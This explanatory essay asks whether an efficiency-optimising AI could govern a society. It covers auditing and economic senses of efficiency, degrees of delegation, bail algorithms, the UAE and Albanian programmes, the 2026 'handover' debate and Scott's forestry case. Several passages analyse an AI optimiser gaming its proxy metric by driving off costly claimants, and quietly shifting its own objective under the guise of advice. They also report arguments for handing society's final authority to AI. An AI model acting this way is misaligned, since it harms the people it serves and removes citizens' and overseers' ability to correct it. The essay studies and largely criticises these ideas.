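# Can a society be governed by an AI that optimises for efficiency?

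## What does it mean for an AI to govern by optimising for efficiency?

Government by optimisation is the proposal that an AI system should take over some or all of the work of the state and run it to maximise a measurable goal, such as the number of services delivered for each pound spent. Supporters expect this to make administration cheaper and more consistent than it is under human officials, and governments already use automated systems for parts of their work. Critics reply that a free society depends on spare capacity, officials who overlook small breaches, the chance to challenge a decision, and public argument between people who want different things, all of which look like waste to anyone who measures only output and cost. Political theorists, economists, computer scientists and scholars of public administration all take part in the dispute, and they use the word "efficiency" in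 different senses.

Imagine a benefits office that decides 100,000 claims a year. It spends £4 million on staff, buildings and computers, or £40 a claim; the benefits come out of another budget. The government installs an AI system and instructs it to minimise the cost per claim.

### Three senses of efficiency

Auditors treat efficiency as a ratio. The National Audit Office, which audits British central government, defines it in its guide *General principles* as the relationship between the output of goods or services and the resources used to produce them. An office becomes more efficient when it gets more of a stated output from the same resources, or the same output from fewer. The guide distinguishes efficiency from economy, which means spending less, and from effectiveness, which compares the results of spending with the results the government intended. An office can therefore be efficient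 but ineffective, for example if it issues 100,000 decisions at low cost but the decisions are wrong.

Economists often use "efficiency" to mean Pareto efficiency, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law*, the Pareto criterion ranks situation x above situation y if and only if everyone considers x at least as good as y and at least one person strictly prefers it. A situation is Pareto efficient when no available alternative is better by this criterion.

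Almost every real policy hurts somebody, so governments that weigh policies in money usually use a looser standard, the Kaldor-Hicks criterion. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Cost-benefit analysis tries to apply this by estimating a net benefit in money, which is the total people would pay to have the change minus the total others would pay to stop it.

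Suppose the AI closes the benefits office's counters and telephone lines and takes claims only online. Running costs fall by £1 million to £3 million for the same 100,000 claims, or £30 each, so the office has become more efficient in the auditor's sense. But 5,000 claimants have no internet connection and must now travel to a library or find a relative to help. They are worse off, so the change fails the Pareto test. If each of them would have paid up to £60 to keep the counters open, their losses total £300,000, and the change passes the money test by £700,000. But if the online form also takes the other 95,000 claimants an extra hour, which they value at £12, they lose a further £1.14 million and the change fails the money test too. The cost per claim is still £30, because the office's accounts don't include claimants' time.

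The £60 figure is also questionable, because what people would pay depends on what they have, and benefit claimants have little. If the same 5,000 people could have afforded to offer £300 each, their loss would have been counted as £1.5 million. That would have been enough to reject the policy even without counting the slow form, though the trip to the library would have been no longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that cost-benefit analysis compares people's well-being on a scale set by the existing distribution of wealth, and that no moral or political argument justifies this scale. The Pareto criterion can also cause problems. The economist Amartya Sen proved that no method of ranking social outcomes can handle every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and also give each person the final say over even one pair of alternatives.

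In practice, offices tend to use the auditor's ratio because they can compute it from their own books. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argues that "efficiency" has come to mean measurable efficiency, and that it often means only keeping costs low, because costs are usually easier to measure than benefits.

### What an optimiser does

To optimise is to search for the action that best meets a stated goal within stated limits. In the benefits office, the objective is to minimise the cost per claim. The options are whatever the system can change: staffing, opening hours, the wording of forms, and the order in which it takes up claims. The limits include rules such as a statute that requires a decision within thirty days. The system looks for the permitted option x that minimises K(x)/N(x), where K(x) is the running cost under that option and N(x) is the number of claims decided. A modern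 AI system can predict both quantities from past data and compare far more options than a team of managers could, but the optimisation problem is the same.

The most important consequence is that anything in neither the objective nor the limits has a weight of zero, so the system will give up any amount of it to improve the score even slightly. Say that 90,000 of the office's claims are simple and cost £30 each, while 10,000 are complicated and cost £130. The average is £40. A longer and more confusing form that led every complicated claimant to give up would bring the average down to £30, the same figure that online claiming achieved. This could happen without anyone wishing those claimants harm. Cost per claim is a measurable proxy for the good administration that people care about, and proxies tend to become less reliable measures once someone optimises for them, a pattern that economists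 call Goodhart's law.

So much depends on who sets the objective and who may change it. In *PPBS*, an essay on the budgeting system of that name, the political scientist Wildavsky (1967) described "pure efficiency" as meeting a fixed objective at the lowest cost, or getting the most of it from fixed resources. But whether an objective is worth pursuing may depend on its cost, and Wildavsky used "mixed efficiency" for cases where an analyst alters the objective to suit the money available. If the AI reports that thirty-day decisions are expensive and recommends sixty days as a more sensible target, it has moved from pure to mixed efficiency, but its proposal to change the objective will look like technical advice.

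The philosopher Innerarity (2025) argues in *Governance of Algorithms* that algorithms are limited in politics because they pursue objectives that somebody has already set and contribute little to setting them. But political ends and technical means are hard to separate. Closing the counters was only a means to a lower cost per claim, but it also determined who would carry the burden.

### Four degrees of delegation

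"AI government" covers arrangements with very little in common. In the mildest, an AI reads each claim, estimates the chance of a mistake and suggests an answer, and a caseworker decides.

Next, AI executes rules. Parliament decides who qualifies for a benefit and how much they receive, the system applies those rules to pay or refuse each claim, and a caseworker opens the file only if the claimant appeals. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025), a framework for using AI in government, gives the example of automated tax processing, where the algorithm is a tool used within strict procedural limits.

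Letting AI write rules is a larger step. The system then chooses what evidence claimants must supply, how long they have to supply it and which claims deserve an investigation, and the minister can strike out any of its rules. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, two legal scholars, draw the same line in The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*. They use "adjudicating" to mean settling individual cases, such as a claim for benefits or a licence, and "regulating" to mean choosing which of many possible rules an agency will put into law.

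The AI also has final authority. If it abolishes a housing supplement because the supplement makes claims slow to process, no minister, court or parliament has the power to restore it.

An argument that is decisive against giving AI final authority may have no force against AI that only executes rules. For example, the objection that citizens could never remove such a ruler is serious for the system that abolished the housing supplement, but it doesn't apply to the system that carries out Parliament's rules, because voters can still replace the Parliament that wrote them. Other objections apply long before anyone proposes to let an AI rule. Errors in individual cases, for instance, are a concern as soon as a system starts refusing claims.

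Defenders of the idea usually would not give the AI final authority. *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) examines an extreme case, in which opaque and highly automated systems choose and carry out policy. (Technocracy is rule by people with technical expertise, justified by the results they produce; algocracy is a newer word for rule in which algorithms make or tightly shape public decisions.) The AI in this case writes rules on a very large scale, but humans still control society's direction and fundamental goals and keep mechanisms of control and backup. It is unclear whether human control would last in practice, since the system would have far more information about its own policies than the people checking them.

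Legislatures have long faced a version of that problem with expert agencies. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for guidance on letting AI systems help regulate AI. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. Courts that cannot tell whether the agency reached the right answer can still check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. "Minimise the cost per claim" is an intelligible enough principle, but on Caputo's model the benefits office would also need someone with the authority to demand reasons for a new rule and send it back.

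Real systems usually mix levels of automation. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes an older scheme by the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allows a different level of automation for each. The benefits office could fully automate the collection of wage records and leave every refusal to a person.

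### What an optimiser might remove

Slack is capacity, time or money held beyond what current demand requires. Caseworkers with nothing to do in a quiet month raise the cost per claim without increasing the number of claims decided, so an optimiser has a reason to let them go.

Tolerance means leaving people alone when they depart from rules or from what others prefer. Officials often show it through discretion, the freedom to decide how, or whether, a rule applies to a case. For example, a caseworker might accept a form two days late because the claimant was in hospital. An optimiser might replace discretion with a flat rule because considering exceptions takes time.

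Contestation means challenging a decision or policy through channels that can change it. Appeals cost money and reopen claims that the office has already counted as finished, so the system can improve its efficiency score by making them harder to bring. Deliberation means making a collective decision by exchanging reasons, which may change people's minds. It is slow, and it may lead the public to choose a different objective, which has no value when scored by the present one.

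Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that cannot be reduced to one scale. But an optimiser needs a single score, so someone has to decide how much each value counts against the others, and the system then applies those weights to every case as though the question were settled. Innerarity gives the example of New York City's system for assigning pupils to schools, which could satisfy as many individual preferences as possible or aim for a balanced social mix. There are good reasons for both aims, and the people affected should decide how much of one to trade for the other.

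An optimiser might remove these things, but it does not have to. A statute could require the office to keep a tenth of its staff time free and to hear every appeal. The system would work within those limits, though it would have no reason to keep more than a tenth free. If its objective included the harm done by late payments in a recession, the system might hire spare caseworkers without a legal requirement. That would depend on whether the designers anticipated the recession and could quantify the harm.

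### The older idea

The hope of replacing politics with expert management is two centuries old. The historian Ben Kafka shows in *The Administration of Things* that Auguste Comte, a younger collaborator of the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon, came up with the formula that rule over people would turn into an administration of things. Friedrich Engels, in *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880), credited Saint-Simon with foreseeing this change and with declaring in 1816 that politics is the science of production. Comte wanted laws discovered by science to replace anybody's arbitrary will. Isaiah Berlin replied in 1958 that the remaining questions become technical, and experts or machines could settle them, only where people agree on ends.

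In the United States, the engineer Frederick Taylor developed a method for pursuing this hope. Under his "scientific management", observers timed workers' movements with a stopwatch and redesigned each job around the fastest way of doing it. Reformers applied the approach to city government. During the Depression, the Technocracy movement of Howard Scott, another engineer, went much further. Its members wanted technical experts to run the whole economy and issue energy certificates in place of money, but the movement faded within a few years.

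The political scientist Dwight Waldo made the lasting objection in *The Administrative State* (1948). Waldo described how Taylor studied the speed of cutting tools and other reformers studied the best height for a garbage truck, and how their followers came to hope that all of social life could be put on a scientific basis. Waldo argued that efficiency cannot itself be a value, because it only describes a relation between things that people value on other grounds. Things are efficient or inefficient "for given purposes", and what is efficient for one purpose may be inefficient for another. A benefits office that has cut its cost to £30 a claim by wearing out the claimants with the most complicated cases is efficient at closing files but poor at relieving hardship.

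## Who wants AI to run government, and what is their best case?

Supporters of AI in government can accept Waldo's point that efficiency always serves some further purpose. They can pick a purpose that nearly everybody shares, such as paying benefits to the people who qualify, and point out that human officials are often bad at it. Existing governments are slow and treat similar people differently, and some of their officials take bribes. The poor suffer most from these failings, because they rely most on public services and can least afford a lawyer or a private alternative. Supporters conclude that if an AI system would make better decisions, it should make them.

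Many supporters of AI in government want software to process claims or adjust regulations while politicians stay in charge. A few people close to the AI industry would go further and let a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, direct all of society.

### The complaint against human government

There is good evidence for the complaint. Using surveys of officials and service users in Peru, *How Does Bribery Affect Public Service Delivery?* (Kaufmann, Montoriol-Garriga and Recanatini, 2008) found that poorer users spent a larger share of their income on bribes than richer ones did, and that bribery discouraged them from seeking services at all.

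Inconsistency is easiest to see where similar cases go to different judges. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag examined about 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges. One judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. A gap that wide is very hard to explain by differences between the applicants, though the figures don't show which judge was more accurate. An AI system could remove this inconsistency by applying one standard to everybody, but it could also be consistently wrong, and then no applicant would have the chance of a better judge.

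Taking officials out of a process can help poor people even when the technology is simple. In *Building State Capacity* (2016), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied cards that the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced to pay wages from a public employment scheme, which checked the recipient's fingerprints. The state introduced the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. Where the cards came first, workers received their money sooner and more predictably, and less of it went missing before it reached them. The cards involved no AI and were not used to decide who deserved help, but they removed an opportunity for local officials to take a cut.

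Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, wanted to extend this approach from payments to rules. In his essay *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation* (2013), O'Reilly proposed that legislatures should set goals, rights and limits in broad laws, and that agencies should revise the detailed regulations underneath whenever they fail to produce the intended result, as programmers revise code. "Algorithmic regulation" has four requirements: a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether it is happening, algorithms that make adjustments as new data arrive, and a periodic, deeper check on whether the algorithms are working.

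In the benefits office, Parliament might set the goal that 95% of eligible people receive their money within thirty days. The system would measure this every week and require less paperwork when payments fell behind. That is the third degree of delegation, in which AI writes rules and humans can strike them out. Its attraction is that it could fix a bad regulation that might otherwise survive for twenty years because nobody had time to amend it. But O'Reilly's examples include spam filters and credit card fraud detection, where the first requirement is unusually easy to meet. Hardly anyone wants more spam, whereas people who use a benefits office disagree about whether wrongly refusing a claim is worse than wrongly paying one, and real-time measurement won't settle that disagreement.

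### Rule by results

Making better decisions does not obviously give anyone the right to make them. A neighbour who would manage your savings better than you do still has no right to take them over. Some political philosophers reply that government is different, because everyone who takes part in it exercises power over others.

Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that nobody has a basic right to power over others. A vote is a form of such power because, unlike control over one's own savings, it helps to decide how others must live. Arneson concludes that people should have political power only to the extent that giving it to them best secures people's fundamental rights. This is an instrumental defence of government, meaning that it judges political institutions by their results. Arneson thinks democracy may well meet this standard, but that it is justified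 only if it does.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares voters with a jury. A defendant could fairly object to being punished on the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence or decided out of spite, and Brennan argues that citizens have the same objection to laws made by an ignorant or irrational electorate. He favours considering epistocracy instead, in which people with more political knowledge have more power.

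Both philosophers wrote about human rulers, but the instrumental argument does not require the ruler to be human. If results alone justify power, and an AI system would produce the best results, then it has the best claim to rule. But all the results have to count, including those that arrive decades later and those that follow if the system goes wrong and nobody can remove it. The argument also needs a standard of good results that people can apply before they know who will rule. Arneson's standard is a theory of rights, but citizens who reject that theory will not agree that the AI has done well merely because it scores highly by it.

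### Bail

The best-known evidence that an algorithm could outperform officials on an important decision comes from the courts. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to base this decision only on the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues collected data on 758,027 such cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm to estimate the risk from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, then tested it on cases they had not used for training.

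The judges had released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear. The researchers simulated a policy that released the same number of people but chose those with the lowest estimated risk. This reduced "crime", the paper's shorthand for a measure that in New York is mainly failure to appear, by up to 24.7%. A policy that instead kept crime at its existing level could cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Similar gains were possible while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic defendants among those jailed.

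Much of the improvement came from defendants whose risk judges had gotten badly wrong. The algorithm predicted a 62.6% risk for the 1% of defendants it rated most dangerous, and judges had released 48.5% of them.

Any study of this kind is seriously limited because nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. Judges might also have noticed something in the courtroom that never entered the records, such as a supportive family in the public seats. If so, defendants who look identical in the data may differ in ways that were visible to the judge but missing from the algorithm's data.

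Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using the differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, a strict judge releases 80, and chance determines which judge a defendant meets. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm jail the ten it ranks as riskiest. They know how the remaining 80 behaved, so they can compare them directly with the 80 the strict judge released. In this comparison, the algorithm did better than the stricter judges. But the method can't test what happens when the algorithm frees somebody whom even the lenient judges would have jailed. The headline figures include such people, so the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records.

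A simulation also assumes that somebody follows the algorithm's advice. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consider a risk score in 2011. Releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court appearances and pretrial crime both increased. Kentucky used a much simpler score than the New York algorithm, so this is weak evidence about what a good algorithm could do, but better evidence about the first degree of delegation, in which AI advises and an official decides. A supporter could reasonably respond that the judges were the problem and that the algorithm should decide alone, which is the second degree. Nobody has shown that the New York gains would hold under that arrangement.

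Bail is also a favourable case because the legislature had already chosen the goal. A judge may care whether a defendant will lose a job or leave a child without a carer, and according to the study, an algorithm can look better than a judge just because it pursues fewer aims. There is no comparable evidence for the third degree. In the nearest experiments, AI designs taxes for a simulated economy in which the programmers set the inhabitants' preferences.

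### The United Arab Emirates

Without waiting for such evidence, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan in April 2026 to move 50% of federal sectors, services and operations to "agentic" AI within two years. Agentic systems carry out a series of actions by themselves, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and lists lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services among the expected benefits. During the two years, the government will assess ministers and directors general on how well they adopt the change, how quickly they implement the new standards and how well they master AI tools.

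In May, the Cabinet required each ministry and federal entity to form a team under its minister or head to set targets and indicators for its own transformation. The first phase covers services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and the government will train 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

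In September the UAE Cabinet extended the programme to its own work by approving a system of 32 specialised AI advisers. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes the advisers as analysing policies and legislation, estimating their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and recommending what to do. Ministers also approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions with the support of agentic AI and the new advisers. The stated aims were continuity of work and swift decision-making.

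The advisers belong to the first degree of delegation and the agentic services mostly to the second. The April plan could reach the third, because the prime minister expects AI to "evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time", and an improvement to a service may change what people must do to receive it. The Cabinet keeps final authority throughout, but it is unclear how much ministers will add to a decision when one system has analysed the proposal, recommended an answer and helped to issue the result. The second degree is also harder to accept in the UAE than elsewhere, because its voters cannot replace the government that sets the rules.

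There is little evidence yet of what the programme has achieved. The September announcement reports more than 308 million digital transactions and 92% customer satisfaction with priority services. But these figures cover government digital services in general and are for 2025, before the agentic programme began. None of the three announcements gives an error rate, a measured saving or the number of automated decisions that people have challenged. The Cabinet planned to review ministries' progress with AI at the government's annual meetings on 8 to 10 November.

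The target measures the share of services moved to AI, which a ministry can raise without making anybody's life better. The April announcement promises continuous assessment of performance and impact, but a minister who will be judged within two years on speed has a reason to automate a service before anyone knows how often it goes wrong. Other governments that automated benefits too quickly have demanded money from thousands of people who did not owe it.

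### Albania

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet member responsible for public procurement, the awarding of government contracts to private firms. Procurement has been a persistent source of corruption in Albania. Rama said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders and that the process would become completely free of corruption.

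Diella was already working as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people find services and obtain official documents. The title of minister gave it no new abilities. It also didn't carry a minister's legal responsibility, because the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. At the launch, the government did not explain how humans would supervise Diella's decisions on tenders. Diella would belong to the second degree if it chose winners under procurement law, as promised, but as a website assistant it barely reaches the first.

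In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors obtained house arrest, on suspicion of rigging tenders, for the director and deputy director of the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which built Diella. The case continued into 2026. The allegations concern people at the agency, and there is no suggestion that Diella took part. They still complicate the argument that AI can replace corrupt officials. Software might score every bid fairly while an official still writes the specification so that only one firm can meet it. Somebody also has to buy the software, decide what information it receives and correct it when it fails, and bribing that person could be worth more than bribing any single procurement officer.

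### The dispute over a handover

Neither country proposes the fourth degree, in which AI has final authority. That idea became the subject of a public quarrel in November 2026, under the name "handover". In *AI*, the commentator Parekh (2026) borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's distinction between handoverism and successionism. Successionists believe that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think that AI systems might serve those interests best from positions of control, provided the systems are "aligned", meaning that they reliably pursue what is good for people.

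Alexander finds the second view plausible. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would consider asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The writer and scientist Teslo (2026) quotes this passage in *Handing over humanity* to oppose it. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent. Even if they could, Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. In Teslo's view, people would be the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer chose.

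It is hard to tell how many people hold this view. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies supports some version of it, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside those companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the essay, so the estimate is an informed impression rather than a survey result.

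Many of the people it counts may be resigned to a handover without wanting one. Teslo's essay opens with an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee calls this "not my preferred outcome" but sees no alternative once superintelligence exists, and fears extinction more. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described the same mood in a lecture at Harvard in October. He called it a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies, shared by people who think this inevitable, whether or not they think it good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball "despises" this consensus and thinks its adherents overestimate how quickly AI will displace people, since earlier predictions implied much higher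 unemployment by now. He also conceded that if companies run by AI began to beat those run by humans, many basic principles of liberalism might not survive. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay version of the lecture, appeared on OpenAI's website on 18 November with a note that the views were his own.

Four days later Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, joined in. Wang was responding to an Anthropic employee's announcement that the company's model Claude had helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Wang wrote that superintelligence would arrive soon and that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", in a post reproduced in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). Wang wanted a technology that would leave all humans with more agency, but found it hard to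 imagine humans keeping control over a system a thousand times more capable than they are. The post is therefore more an appeal to avoid the usual path to superintelligence than an explanation of how humans could stay in charge on it.

On 25 November, the news site Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said that some employees had come to agree that people would eventually give authority to superintelligent systems, that this could happen safely, and that in many cases it would be the right choice. Mills attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others the idea that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person.

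Unnamed "proponents" argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all. Mills did not attribute this argument to Amodei by name, but did quote him as saying in February, of "life-critical, safety-critical cases", that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills also reported Amodei's view that there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

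Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that people should never trade "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-government. He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task from beginning to end. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he finds more AI autonomy clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, though he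 would slow or stop some uses to limit job losses or to prevent AI from building more powerful AI without supervision. Axios stood by its reporting.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", which is very close to Amodei's stated position. Each company has a commercial reason to look like the one that protects human control. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about agency while building the same kinds of product as everyone else.

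Observers disagree about whether to believe the denial. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that it matched Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Parekh lists one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, as expecting a "handoff", which does not mean that Brown recommends one. The journalist Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects instead that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that could replace people.

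On the public record, Amodei has supported giving AI control of many tasks but rejected giving it control of government. Mowshowitz's criticism is harder to answer, because it applies to all the companies and doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. He argues that their leaders have no workable plan for avoiding a handover after they build superintelligence, even though they know people don't want one. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building it.

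### From driving to governing

The comparison with self-driving cars makes the clearest case that whoever decides better should decide, and for cars the argument is good. Passengers choose where to go, and nearly all of them want to arrive uninjured. Researchers can compare the cars' injuries per million miles with those of human drivers on similar roads and get an answer within months. If a new version of the software is dangerous, a regulator can take it off the road.

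Some public decisions resemble this, such as forecasting a flood or spotting an invoice that an office has paid twice, because people agree on the goal and can check the result. Bail in New York came fairly close, because the law specified which risk mattered, although there was no data on what jailed defendants would have done if released. In such cases it would be strange to prefer a worse decision just because a human made it.

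Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to lower its speed limits. The system predicts, correctly, that a lower limit would prevent ten deaths a year and add three minutes to each of 200,000 daily trips, or 10,000 hours a day. Its record of accurate forecasts is an excellent reason to believe both numbers, but no reason to let it decide whether preventing the deaths matters more than avoiding the delays. A parent whose child walks to school and a courier paid per delivery can accept the same forecast and want different limits, and no data comparable to crash statistics would show which of them is mistaken.

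A supporter of handover could answer that somebody has to make the choice, and that a superintelligent system might weigh the parent's interests against the courier's with more knowledge and less prejudice than a city council. That may be right, but it is a claim about moral judgement, and the safety record of cars provides no evidence for it. People would have to trust the system's values before they could accept its assessment of its own choices. They would also have only one such government to observe, and if it had final authority, they could not withdraw it the way a regulator withdraws a faulty car.

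Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing fits this difference well, but it is harder to maintain in practice than it sounds. Deciding a benefit claim is a task, and so are choosing what evidence to accept and recommending the next year's rules. An AI system that did all of this, and decided every claim, would have most of the benefits office's power even though nobody had voted to give it that power. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, has a similar fear on a larger scale, that within five, ten or twenty years people may no longer understand the finance and politics that control their lives. Ministers who no longer understood the system could still have the legal right to overrule it, but they would not know when to do so.

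## Can a central optimiser know enough about the people it governs?

Some of the facts a government needs are easier to collect than others. A benefits office knows how many claims it receives and what each one costs. It is much less likely to know that a claimant earns a little by selling eggs, that her brother drives her to market, and that she earns nothing when his van breaks down, because its forms have no question about the van. Yet supporters of AI government usually assume that a powerful enough system would have the facts it needed to decide well.

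The political scientist James Scott and the economist Friedrich Hayek both doubted that a central authority could gather knowledge like this. Scott studied states that had reorganised forests, farms and cities, while Hayek wrote about markets. They had very different politics, and both wrote before modern AI.

### Legibility and mētis

Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), uses "legibility" to mean arranging a society so that a central authority can count, record and steer it. The officials of an early modern king knew little about how many subjects he had, what they owned or how much they harvested. Without this information, states could not reliably tax or conscript people, so they gradually introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land registers.

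Each of these turned a varied local custom into an entry that an official in the capital could read. Suppose one family in a village ploughs a field, another grazes sheep on the stubble, and everyone gathers fallen wood along its edge. The land register has space for one owner. Once tax collectors and courts rely on the register, the registered owner has the field and the others lose their customary use of it, even though the surveyor only meant to record who held what. Scott compares such simplifications to abridged maps that, when backed by state power, can remake much of what they depict.

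Scott does not think legibility is bad in itself, since the same records can help a government relieve the poor or round up a minority. In his account, a full-scale disaster needs four conditions at once. The first is this administrative ordering of nature and society. The second is "high modernism", a great confidence that experts can redesign social life scientifically. The third is an authoritarian state willing to force the design on people, and the fourth is a society too weak to resist, often because of war, revolution or economic collapse. He accepts that the same confidence can lead to useful reform where planners have to negotiate with organised citizens.

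These conditions explain how a bad plan goes ahead, but not why it is bad. Scott argues that plans go wrong because their designers leave out the informal practices that every formal scheme depends on. In a work-to-rule strike, employees do exactly what the rulebook requires and nothing more, and production nearly stops. Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that normally fills the gaps in the rules, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A plan may work quite well if it leaves room for mētis, but suppressing mētis destroys knowledge that the plan needs.

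### The German forests

Scott's model case is the scientific forestry that Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800, when wood was running short and rulers wanted a dependable income from their forests. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, an early forester, had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot, tagging every tree with a nail whose colour matched the tree's size. They used the number of nails left over to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained. Foresters could use tables of these figures to estimate the yield of a whole forest from an office.

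The tables recorded wood that the state could sell. They left out the leaves that villagers fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine and the twigs they burned, as well as nearly all the animals and other plants. This did little harm while the tables only described the forest, but the foresters then began planting forests to match the tables. They cleared underbrush and dead trees, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted new trees all at once in straight rows. They replaced old forests of mainly broadleaved trees with conifers, especially the Norway spruce, which is hardy and grows fast.

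This was a great success by the foresters' measure. The new forests reversed the decline in the wood supply and earned more from the same land, and unskilled crews could manage them by following a few rules. Peasants lost their grazing, food and medicines, but the foresters had never included those in their tables. Because a crop of trees could take eighty years to mature, the success outlasted the careers of the people responsible for it. The second planting grew much worse. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30% of its production over two or three generations.

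The first spruces had apparently lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Without leaf litter, dead wood, and the insects, birds and mammals that depended on them, the soil became thinner and poorer. Pests that specialised in spruce multiplied, and storms did more damage to trees that were all the same age. Foresters tried to put back some of what they had removed, with nest boxes, reintroduced spiders, and ant colonies that schoolchildren looked after. Scott gives *Waldsterben*, "forest death", as the German word for the worst cases. This is misleading, because the word became common only in the 1980s, when Germans used it for damage they blamed mainly on air pollution.

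The most worrying part of the story for modern optimisation is the delay. The foresters had excellent data on timber, but nobody was measuring the soil, so an AI system trained on every measurement they made in the first eighty years would probably have recommended more spruce.

### Villages in Tanzania

In Tanzania, the missing knowledge was much easier to find. Between 1973 and 1976, President Julius Nyerere's government moved at least 5 million people into planned villages. Nyerere wanted to bring them schools, clinics and clean water, and had earlier insisted that nobody should be forced to move. But he also wanted quick results, and officials burned many houses to stop their owners from going back.

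Officials preferred to put the new villages along main roads so that they could easily reach and monitor them. According to Scott, roughly 60% of the villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation, and many were far from water and firewood. The country needed huge food imports from 1973 to 1975, although drought was also partly to blame. The farmers knew the land well and could have warned the planners about most of these problems. But officials used village meetings to give instructions, and Nyerere admitted that some leaders did not listen.

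### Prices and the calculation debate

Hayek's argument came out of a dispute about whether socialism could work. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners who abolished markets in land, machinery and raw materials would have no prices for them, and so could not tell whether a new railway was worth the steel. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in the 1930s that planners could set trial prices, then raise them for anything that ran short and lower them for anything that piled up, much as a market does.

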